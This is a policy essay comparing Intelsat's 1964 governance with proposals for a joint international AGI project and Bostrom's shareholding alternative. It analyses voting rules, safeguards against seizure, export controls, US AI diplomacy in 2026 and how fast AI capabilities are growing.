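Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. That is about 50 times the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). Members would also have to accept checks that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill's summary describes a complete ban on frontier training outside the project, but Forethought's draft treaty allows these exceptions. A related note in the series gives the reason, which is to restrict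 only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and to encourage helpful ones such as forecasting.

A country could be in good standing without joining. It would have to stay below the threshold unless it had permission to exceed it, and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return, it would get a share of the profits, access to the models the project chose to offer, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Intelsat, by contrast, offered service to non-members without asking them to give up their own satellites.

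Several safeguards are meant to keep the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. MacAskill thinks the United States might well reject the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If this proved technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which can divide a key into nine pieces so that any six reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing.

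Like the 1964 agreements, the treaty would be temporary. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. Forethought favors interim terms partly because the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, whose rules Forethought does not want the founders to fix in advance. But the draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. When Intelsat's members missed theirs, the old terms, which favored Comsat, stayed in force.

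### Who could outvote whom?

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the values and loyalties that the AI may have
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join
- which countries are in good standing
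- changes to the treaty

Budgets were on the equivalent list in 1964 but are not on this one, so the United States could set them alone.

MacAskill did not work out how these rules would interact with the sale of shares. The calculations here apply his percentages and assume that only shares with voting rights count toward the total.

Suppose first that countries bought the whole 23% and that all shares carried votes. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision. With all eight of the other founders, it would have 67%. If those eight held equal shares, losing one of them would leave it with 65.1%, short of the threshold. But it could also get the 14.7 points from countries that were not founders, which would hold 33 points between them, and pass the decision even if all eight other founders voted against it.

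Companies and individuals could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%.

It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. MacAskill ties votes to equity, which suggests it would. But Forethought's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, and many of these countries would not be members. The table shows both possibilities.

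| Does the 10% carry votes? | Who holds the 23%? | US share of votes | US and the other founders | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Countries | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| Yes | Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| No | Countries | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| No | Companies, or nobody yet | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States would reach two-thirds once companies held 22 of the 23 points if the 10% carried votes, or 12 points if it did not. Both figures assume that members exclude shares without votes from the total. If those shares still counted, the United States would stay at 52% however many shares companies bought, and would always need other countries' support.

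MacAskill's summary includes a second condition that would solve the problem. At least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to a major decision, so any four could block one regardless of their shares. But the draft treaty omits this condition, along with the shut-off switches and the divided weights. Under that draft, if the United States had 67.5% of the votes, it could choose the company, release a model or amend the treaty without any other country's consent.

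The 1964 agreements avoided this weakness by requiring important decisions to receive 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, so Comsat could never pass one alone, however large its share. If MacAskill's treaty used the same formula and the United States had 67.5% of the votes, a major decision would need 80%. When all shares carry votes, the two designs require similar support from other members. Comsat needed about 32% of the other members' votes in 1964, and the United States would need about 31% under MacAskill's rules.

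### What is borrowed and what is new

| Feature | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's design | Borrowed or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share | 61%, with a minimum of 50.6% | 52% | Borrowed |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes, with other members present | Majority of votes | Borrowed, without the quorum |
| Important decisions | 12.5 votes more than the largest member had | Two-thirds of votes and, in the summary only, two-thirds of founders | Borrowed in principle, with a new formula |
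| Founders | 19 mostly allied countries | Nine allied countries | Borrowed |
| Permanent terms | Target date of January 1970 | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if earlier | Borrowed |
| Technical work | Contractors, under Comsat's management | Contractors, with no named manager | Partly borrowed |
| Basis of shares | Forecast telephone traffic | Percentages fixed in the treaty | New |
| Private investors | Could buy stock in Comsat | Could buy shares in the project itself, without votes | New |
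| Non-members | Could lease capacity | Would receive equity and access if they stayed below the training threshold | New |
| Competing projects | Members endorsed a single system, with no effective ban | Permission needed above 10^27 operations | New |
| Protection against an American takeover | None | Shut-off switches, divided weights, half the computing power abroad | New |

The lack of a manager is a significant gap, because managing Intelsat gave Comsat influence well beyond its votes. MacAskill describes the contractors and a board of governors with a seat for every country that has made more than 1% of the investment, but he does not specify who would supervise the contractors from day to day. If an American agency did, the United States would regain much of the influence that the voting rules were meant to limit. If an international staff did, the founders would have to settle in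 advance a question that Intelsat's members took until 1979 to settle.

Intelsat is evidence that allies will accept weighted voting and temporary terms, but it doesn't tell us whether countries would stop training their own models in exchange for a share of someone else's, because its members never had to make a comparable sacrifice.

MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project to an American government project, regulated private companies or a UN-led project. But he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the design. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Either would weaken the case for replacing private development.

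### Bostrom's alternative: shares in AI companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more private companies build AGI under government regulation, and that investors around the world, including individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Much of this already exists, since anyone with access to the stock market can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. Bostrom offers the model for comparison with others and is not strongly committed to it.

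A joint AI project could be widely owned but controlled by a few shareholders. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries ten, and a third class, which could go to key founders, carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares belonged to the third class and the rest were ordinary, that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only examples, and he would prefer to spread voting rights widely too.

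He has several reasons to prefer this model to an Intelsat for AGI. Companies and their investors already exist, so setting it up would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. Private investors could provide the money, whereas many governments might struggle to pay their share of a leading project. AI companies would probably prefer running their own projects to working as contractors on someone else's. Wealthy and politically influential shareholders, in the United States and abroad, would also have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure.

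Bostrom argues that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. If the government takes private property, the Constitution requires it to pay compensation, and foreign owners can sue. He gives the example of the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would continue to cooperate fully afterward, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology.

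That agreement was never a ratified treaty, which weakens it as evidence against an Intelsat for AGI. The United States treated the Intelsat treaty with more respect, and followed its consultation procedure even after deciding in 1984 to allow competitors.

Compensation would also be a poor substitute for influence over AGI. Bostrom recounts that the US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. If the United States seized an AGI company, foreign shareholders might likewise win a payment long after they had lost any say in how the technology was used.

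Even without a seizure, foreign shareholders would have limited influence. The American government could overrule the company on safety, restrict foreign investors' voting rights and block exports of its best models. Foreigners could then share in the profits without having access to those models. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China might keep their own projects for this reason, but thinks they would have more reason to if the United States built AGI in a purely national project. He also sees an advantage in involving both a company and a government, because either could stop a dangerous model.

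Another objection is that the model favors people who are already rich. Bostrom answers with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership. If Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the figure would be 0.96. This is a good argument against an American national project, but it does not show that the model would be more equal than MacAskill's design, which would set aside 10% for countries that had bought nothing.

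Some readers objected that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies, who they believed had made a catastrophe more likely. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for this reason when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could still raise taxes on extremely large fortunes.

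Bostrom concedes some advantages to an Intelsat for AGI. People might regard a partnership of governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. Other countries might also do better on taxes, because a company pays taxes mainly to the country where it is incorporated. And China might be more willing to close its own projects for a joint one than for an American company, though he considers either outcome remote.

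The choice between the two models depends largely on what other countries want most. Shares in a company would be easier to obtain and would probably protect their money better. Votes in a treaty organization would give them a more direct say over when to release an AI model, as long as the United States could not outvote them on its own. Bostrom and MacAskill both doubt that legal promises would be enough. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to American data centers, which would shut down if too many of those countries stopped sending approval. This resembles MacAskill's switches, except that no single country could stop the work.

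### Earlier proposals and current plans

Proposals for a joint AI project are older than the comparison with Intelsat. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single secure facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud computing companies block large training runs everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop if it could not prove them safe. In the same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI.

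Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to such a ban. MacAskill instead started from what the United States might accept, which explains both its 52% share and his much looser limit on outside training.

Belfield's September 2024 design is closer to MacAskill's. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together. They would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. This would let the partners test how they worked together before committing hundreds of billions of dollars, but Belfield expects that building the institutions he describes could take years or decades.

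Other proposals would restrict AI without building it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with an executive council that would at first include only the United States and China. The council could take new action only if both agreed. Weighted voting would make little sense there, because the treaty is meant to restrain two rivals, and neither would accept being outvoted.

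Governments' discussions in 2026 have also been mostly about rules. At a G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The meeting produced no binding commitments. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

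The nearest thing to a joint AI project is European and does not include the United States. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that should start work in the second quarter of 2027. It is partly meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese AI, much as Symphonie and Ariane were meant to reduce its reliance on American satellites and rockets. Its initial funding is just over €1 billion, roughly a thousandth of what MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade.

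## Does the United States have similar reasons to share AI today?

Only some of the reasons that led the United States to share satellites apply to AI. The United States again wants allies to use its technology instead of a rival's, and it depends on other countries for advanced chips, though it never depended on them for satellites. But an American AI company can sell its services abroad without giving anyone there a share in them, and the US government now promotes such sales. Its agreements with allies offer them access and consultation, but no vote on decisions about the leading models.

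### How far ahead is the United States?

Symphonie, Western Europe's first communications satellite, reached orbit in December 1974, ten years after Intelsat was founded. In AI, by contrast, the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading American ones.

These two gaps are not directly comparable, because the Europeans were America's partners and China is its rival. The United States is further ahead of its likely partners in AI than it is of China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power (an influential country that is not a superpower, such as Canada or Germany) can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

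The bigger change is that the rival can now supply those partners. In 1964 the Soviet Union had no communications satellite to offer a European government that rejected the American terms, but today a government that dislikes American terms for AI can run a Chinese model on its own computers. This gives the United States more reason to make an attractive offer, though a lower price or a local data center might be enough.

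A short lead over China could make a joint project either more or less attractive to the United States. In his 2026 design for Forethought, MacAskill argues that pooling countries' resources could lengthen the lead and give the project time to pause at dangerous moments. But he warns that a joint project might be more bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors, and that more participants would make the models harder to guard. Both problems matter more when the lead is short. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree, which was quick for so many governments but longer than the current American lead. Companies could keep working during the talks, so delay is probably a greater risk after the project takes over.

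In 1964, when its lead in satellite communications was widely expected to shrink, the United States gave up later influence in exchange for early control. Forethought points out in its 2025 report that the United States would have less reason to make that trade with AI if it expected its lead to grow.

US allies could have good reason to distrust temporary terms, because an interim agreement favors whichever side expects to be stronger when the talks reopen. In 1964 that side was the Europeans, but it could be the United States if AI starts to speed up its own development. MacAskill's design could postpone the permanent terms until after AGI, so the allies would be taking a bigger risk than the Europeans took unless the design's shut-off switches and divided model weights worked.

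### Chips instead of earth stations

To run an international satellite service, the United States needed foreign earth stations and other countries' votes on radio frequencies. For AI, it needs advanced chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought calls both companies irreplaceable for now and concludes that American allies have more bargaining power than they had in the 1960s. It adds that this could change if the United States built up its own industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI.

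But chips, unlike earth stations, keep working without the supplier's cooperation. Every satellite call depended on a foreign operator keeping its station running, whereas a chip's maker has no further role once the buyer has it. Taiwan or the Netherlands could therefore delay new American data centers but could not shut down existing ones.

Foreign customers also have less power than they did with Intelsat. If Germany had refused to use Intelsat, Americans could not have called Germany by satellite. American AI sellers would lose German revenue if Germany refused to buy from them, but they could serve everyone else as before.

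American law also applies to the foreign part of the supply chain, so the United States helps decide who can buy chips made in Taiwan. A Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Data centers, exporters and foreign chip factories must check who owns their customers.

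Partners' money would be more useful now than it was in 1964. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares, about $2 billion in today's money, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. MacAskill expects the largest AI training run to cost $1 trillion by 2030, 500 times as much. Still, American companies can sell shares to foreign investors without giving foreign governments a vote.

Energy gives the proposed founders little extra influence, because MacAskill thinks electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in most of their countries. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could offer both energy and large investment funds, but neither is on his list of founders.

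### What would play Comsat's part?

Forethought contrasts the US government's large role in early satellites with its small role in AI, where companies lead the work and own almost all the chips. This somewhat overstates the difference, since AT&T and Hughes developed much of the satellite technology themselves. A more important difference is that Congress authorized Comsat in 1962, before any company was selling telephone service by satellite, so it could create a new company without taking over an existing business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have AI products, customers and shareholders.

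Congress could copy Comsat by creating a company in which AI developers held half the shares and the public held the rest, with a limit on each developer's votes. The company would still need the developers' models and staff, so it would probably have to hire the developers as contractors, as MacAskill proposes.

The developers would give up more than Hughes did as Comsat's contractor, because they could no longer freely train their own most powerful models. MacAskill suggests that, besides paying for larger training runs, governments could commit to buying large numbers of chips in advance, commission power plants and waive environmental restrictions. These benefits are substantial, but a government could provide most of them without a joint project.

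A government agency could represent the United States instead. It would have clearer authority to negotiate with other governments, but it would need to hire technical experts quickly, as Forethought notes.

Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen such champions and help them sell abroad. Many compete with one another, so none could easily represent the United States in a joint project as Comsat did in Intelsat.

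The US government still has some power over privately owned AI. Export controls let it decide which foreign customers get a crucial technology, as its control over rocket launches did in the 1960s. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era, which understates the importance of these controls. But export controls do not let the United States give other governments a share in a private company's models.

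### Selling AI to allies

President Trump's Executive Order 14320 directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration, which runs the department's export program, says the program is meant to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. The Kennedy administration had a similar aim when it promoted satellites to win influence from the Soviet Union. Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies."

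From April to June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce accepted proposals from groups of companies for packages that included everything from hardware to applications. It received 78 proposals (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026) and named the first 33 groups on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then, "SI," for "Super Intelligence," had replaced "AI" in the program's name.

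American diplomats will offer foreign governments and companies a menu of these packages. When a customer chooses one, the sellers get priority help from the US government, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering a complete package.

This resembles renting satellite channels to the Europeans, which American officials considered in early 1964. Selling AI likewise keeps negotiations simple and leaves Americans in control, and today's companies do not need a foreign co-owner to provide the other end of the connection.

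The AI exports program may not bring the United States much additional influence. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Approving such deals does little to change which country's AI customers use.

### Pax Silica

The main American partnership with allies on AI is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* lists nine founding countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and describes Taiwan as a guest. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the European Union joined on 25 June. Pax Silica had 24 members by then, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026).

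That week the United States also published a declaration on AI policy that nearly three dozen countries had signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favor growth over strict regulation. The United States therefore gained support for its preferred approach to regulation without giving the signatories a vote over American AI.

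On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which identifies technologies and infrastructure to protect, including chip manufacturing, ports and energy networks. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favor innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- supply chains
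- secure industrial and logistics hubs
- the security of AI itself

The signatories included only five of the nine founders in MacAskill's design: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not sign.

The money involved is modest. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and foreign state funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be only an eighth of Intelsat's original $200 million budget when that budget is adjusted for inflation.

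Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, told IANS that it was a "two-way street" and that members could help set its priorities. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less concerned with restricting access to frontier AI. This could make American AI easier for allies to obtain, but access and consultation would not by themselves give them control.

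| What a partner gets | Intelsat in 1964 | American SI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Satellite capacity | The AI systems it buys | A general commitment to mutually beneficial access |
| Ownership | A share of the satellites | No share in the supplier's models | No share in AI models |
| Influence | Weighted votes on satellites, budgets and contracts | A choice of packages | Consultation and working groups |

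Singapore's case shows that a partner can still face restrictions on advanced chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before a new Commerce Department rule was due to take effect. The rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, which the department considers one of five countries with a higher risk that chips will be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Singaporean company may need a license for chips that an American competitor can import without one.

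Intelsat's members had no vote on American export controls either, but they owned part of the satellites and could block some decisions about them.

### Could the allies demand more?

In 1963 the Europeans gave up the idea of threatening to build a rival system because their technology was too far behind. Some American allies are now planning to develop more AI themselves. Besides the European Future AI Lab, there is an AI alliance that Canada's government showcased in September, described in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026).

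Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted Canada and the European Union to go further. The experts proposed a Middle Power Charter, under which democracies would cooperate on technologies important to their security and economies. Tapscott wants each country to develop its own essential digital capabilities and share the rest of the work with trusted partners. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on Britain to help bring middle powers together.

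Most of this work is meant to reduce dependence on the United States rather than to win a share in an American project. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), an interview with Canada's UN representative, David Lametti, describes a policy of building national capacity and forming coalitions on particular issues. But having an alternative could also help the allies get better terms in an American project, because they could reject a poor offer.

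MacAskill suggests that they could threaten an "Airbus for AGI," after the aircraft manufacturer that European governments backed to compete with American companies. They could also:

- withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from the United States, or supply China instead
- close their markets to American AI
- bar their citizens from working on American projects
- buy as many chips as possible and reserve them for a joint project

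Several of these threats would be hard to carry out. The European lab has far too little money for a training run of the size MacAskill expects. Countries could stockpile chips only if the United States did not restrict exports. Closing markets is more practical, but customers would lose access to some of the best models.

Withholding equipment would do the most damage, but the Netherlands would lose sales and risk American retaliation, while every member of a joint project would benefit. The Dutch would therefore probably need the other allies to share the burden. The Europeans showed similar unity in 1964, when they insisted on negotiating together. But today's allies belong to several overlapping groups, and many have already joined Pax Silica without winning a share in American AI.

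### Would the United States join a consortium?

MacAskill makes the main case that the United States has similar reasons to share AI today. He thinks a joint project could give the United States money, talent and a more secure supply of chips, while leaving it in control of most decisions. Forethought's 2025 report adds that other countries might regard the project as more legitimate, which could bring it more customers. The table compares these benefits with what the United States can get by other means.

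| Benefit | Without a joint project | What a joint project could add |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Private investors and foreign funds | Direct contributions from governments |
| Researchers | American companies recruit abroad | People unwilling to help one country dominate |
| Chips | Purchases, export controls and Pax Silica | Binding promises to supply the project first |
| Influence abroad | Exports of American AI | Greater legitimacy among members |
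| Limits on any one group's power | American courts, Congress and elections | Foreign votes on major decisions |

A joint project would therefore add something in each case, but the United States can already get much of what it wants without one. The limits on power would be the hardest to get another way, but they are also what a president might be least willing to accept.

How much the additional benefits matter depends on what American leaders expect from AI. According to MacAskill, if they expect it to be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost will be one of the better arguments for a joint project. If they instead expect AI to improve itself so quickly that it transforms the economy within a few years, they may accept much larger concessions. In that case, other countries would also fear losing all their power and might make threats that seem implausible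 today.

He thinks the first situation is more likely to occur, but that a joint project is more likely in the second. He acknowledges that many of the threats he lists are far from anything governments would do now, but thinks they might not need to be very credible because the United States would give up so little. But his design would require other countries' consent to release or deploy a model, at least when private investors did not hold too many shares. Giving up sole control over those decisions would be a large concession for an American government or AI company.

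Forethought's 2025 report lists differences between Intelsat and AI that give some reasons to think the United States would refuse to share AI. It says private ownership and the military importance of AI would make a joint project harder, and that a growing American lead could make the United States less willing to share control. Bostrom argues that AI companies would rather run their own projects, which also suggests the United States would refuse. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI*, treats American unilateralism as a fact that middle powers must work around.

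American policy in 2026 supports this side, though the United States is not acting entirely alone, since it has recruited two dozen partners to Pax Silica. It is seeking allies as suppliers, customers and supporters of its approach to regulation. It would have more reason to offer them part ownership if they could jointly withhold something it could not buy elsewhere, as the European telephone operators could in 1964.

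## Would such an arrangement hold for a faster and more dangerous technology?

An Intelsat for AGI would face harder conditions than Intelsat did. AI is changing faster than satellites did, and the leading country might extend its lead instead of losing it. Thieves can copy a finished model, and a serious mistake could do great harm. Interim terms could probably cope with the speed of change. The larger weakness is the promise to renegotiate, which persuaded the Europeans to accept American control in 1964. It could become worthless if the leader no longer needed its partners.

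### How much would change during the talks?

Intelsat's founders needed two years to reach an agreement, and the permanent terms took effect eight and a half years later. For comparison, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

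At that rate, task length would double about 6.7 times in 24 months, growing about a hundredfold. It would rise from 27 hours, the longest that METR reported for public models, to about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work for one person. The table applies the same calculation to other stages of the Intelsat talks. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of METR's earlier estimate of the long-run trend.

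| Stage | Length | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome meeting to signing, 1964 | 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| Communications Satellite Act to signing, 1962–64 | 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |
| Formal talks on the definitive agreements, 1969–71 | 27 months | 180 times | 14 times |
| Signing of the interim agreements to the definitive agreements in force, 1964–73 | 102 months | 340 million times | 24,000 times |

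Nobody should extend the trend very far, because the bottom row implies a task 340 million times as long as 27 hours, which would take one person more than four million years.

Even the two-year figure is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI is likely to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the AI can work alone. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. In METR's notes on the method's limitations (2026), one of the paper's main authors reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve reading a computer screen. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer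 to fix.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10% in either direction, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 67 to 170 in two years.

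It is much less clear that ordinary work is changing at the same rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolations gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while his central estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and nine minutes for Google's. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

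But even growth far slower than a hundredfold would be a problem for governments. If AI could do a day's work when talks opened and 11 days' work when they ended, governments might have divided costs and votes for a technology whose value and dangers had since changed.

Intelsat's founders dealt with a smaller version of this problem. They had not settled which orbit was best, so they let the Committee choose the type of satellite for the global system. Forethought's 2026 draft treaty similarly lets the project change the computing threshold above which members need permission to train a model.

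Security treaties have also had to adapt. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five international agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. They note that hypersonic weapons challenged New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, and recommend that the governing bodies of any AI agreement include strong technical experts.

A faster technology therefore makes early Intelsat more useful as a model, since a few founders could start under interim terms and delegate the details. Talks on a joint AI project might still go more slowly than those in 1964. Forethought's 2025 report points out that the Europeans' weak position helped make the Intelsat talks quick, and that allies with more bargaining power may hold out for a better deal.

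### Would the leader keep its promise?

In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink. It did, and by 1971 the other members were strong enough to cap the American vote and end Comsat's management. If an AI lead grew instead, the same promise could fail in the following way:

1. The leading country needs its partners' money and chips, so it promises them more control later.
2. The partners pay, the suppliers deliver the chips, and the project builds AGI.
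3. The AGI speeds up research on better AI. The leader benefits most, because it has half of the data centers and probably most of the researchers on its territory.
4. By the time the renegotiation is due, the leader can manage without its partners, and they cannot build a rival system soon enough to matter.
5. The leader stalls or offers very little, and the partners have no effective way to respond.
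6. Partners who foresee all this ask for guarantees before they join, or stay out.

This is a commitment problem. The leader may be sincere when it makes the promise, but it cannot prove that it will still want to keep the promise once it is much stronger.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes an extreme case. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might be able to automate almost the entire economy, build an army and disarm every other military without bloodshed. The project could still choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative and say the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how much of it happens inside one project.

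There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of the leading companies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence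 within a year.

However, faster progress may not produce a bigger lead. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If both sides double their pace, the follower will reach the leader's present level in three months instead of six. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year the follower will be 18 months behind, measured at its own pace. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show which of these is happening. So far the best Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the American leaders, which suggests that nobody has pulled far ahead yet.

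A leader might also keep its promise for the sake of its reputation. The American concessions of 1971 are only weak evidence for this, because the United States still needed its partners then.

### Do the proposed safeguards solve the problem?

To avoid relying on trust alone, MacAskill's design would divide the encrypted model weights among the nine founders, give their leaders switches that could shut down the data centers, and put half the computing power outside the United States.

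Dividing the weights would protect a model in storage, since at least six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt it. But the project has to decrypt a model to use it, which would put a working copy in data centers on American soil. Unless the hardware prevented copying, a government that seized one of those data centers might get the whole model. It could also train a replacement, because the researchers would know how they had made the original. With half the chips and all else equal, the United States would need about twice as long as the first training run took.

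Because any six founders could decrypt the model, six of the eight allies could also do so without American consent and run it in their own data centers. This would protect the allies against an American takeover, but it could also give the United States a reason to reject the plan.

The switches would work only if the other founders noticed a takeover in time. American engineers would have physical access to the American data centers and might disable the switches first, or copy the weights to computers outside the project. Letting each of the nine leaders stop everything would also mean that any of them could interrupt the project over an unrelated dispute. In the milder version, where each founder could destroy only its own chips, the American half would keep running.

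Foreign data centers are the simplest of these protections, because a host government can cut off the electricity without any special technology. The data centers and the supply of new chips would matter only as long as the project needed them. An AGI that greatly improved efficiency, or helped the United States build its own chip industry, could remove both kinds of influence.

MacAskill and Hadshar also use probability to argue for putting several governments in charge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any one leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would all have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four risks are independent and that no leader can act alone. If the American president could seize the project without the others, the risk would return to 20%. The benefit depends more on physical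 control over the data centers and weights than on the number of countries in the treaty.

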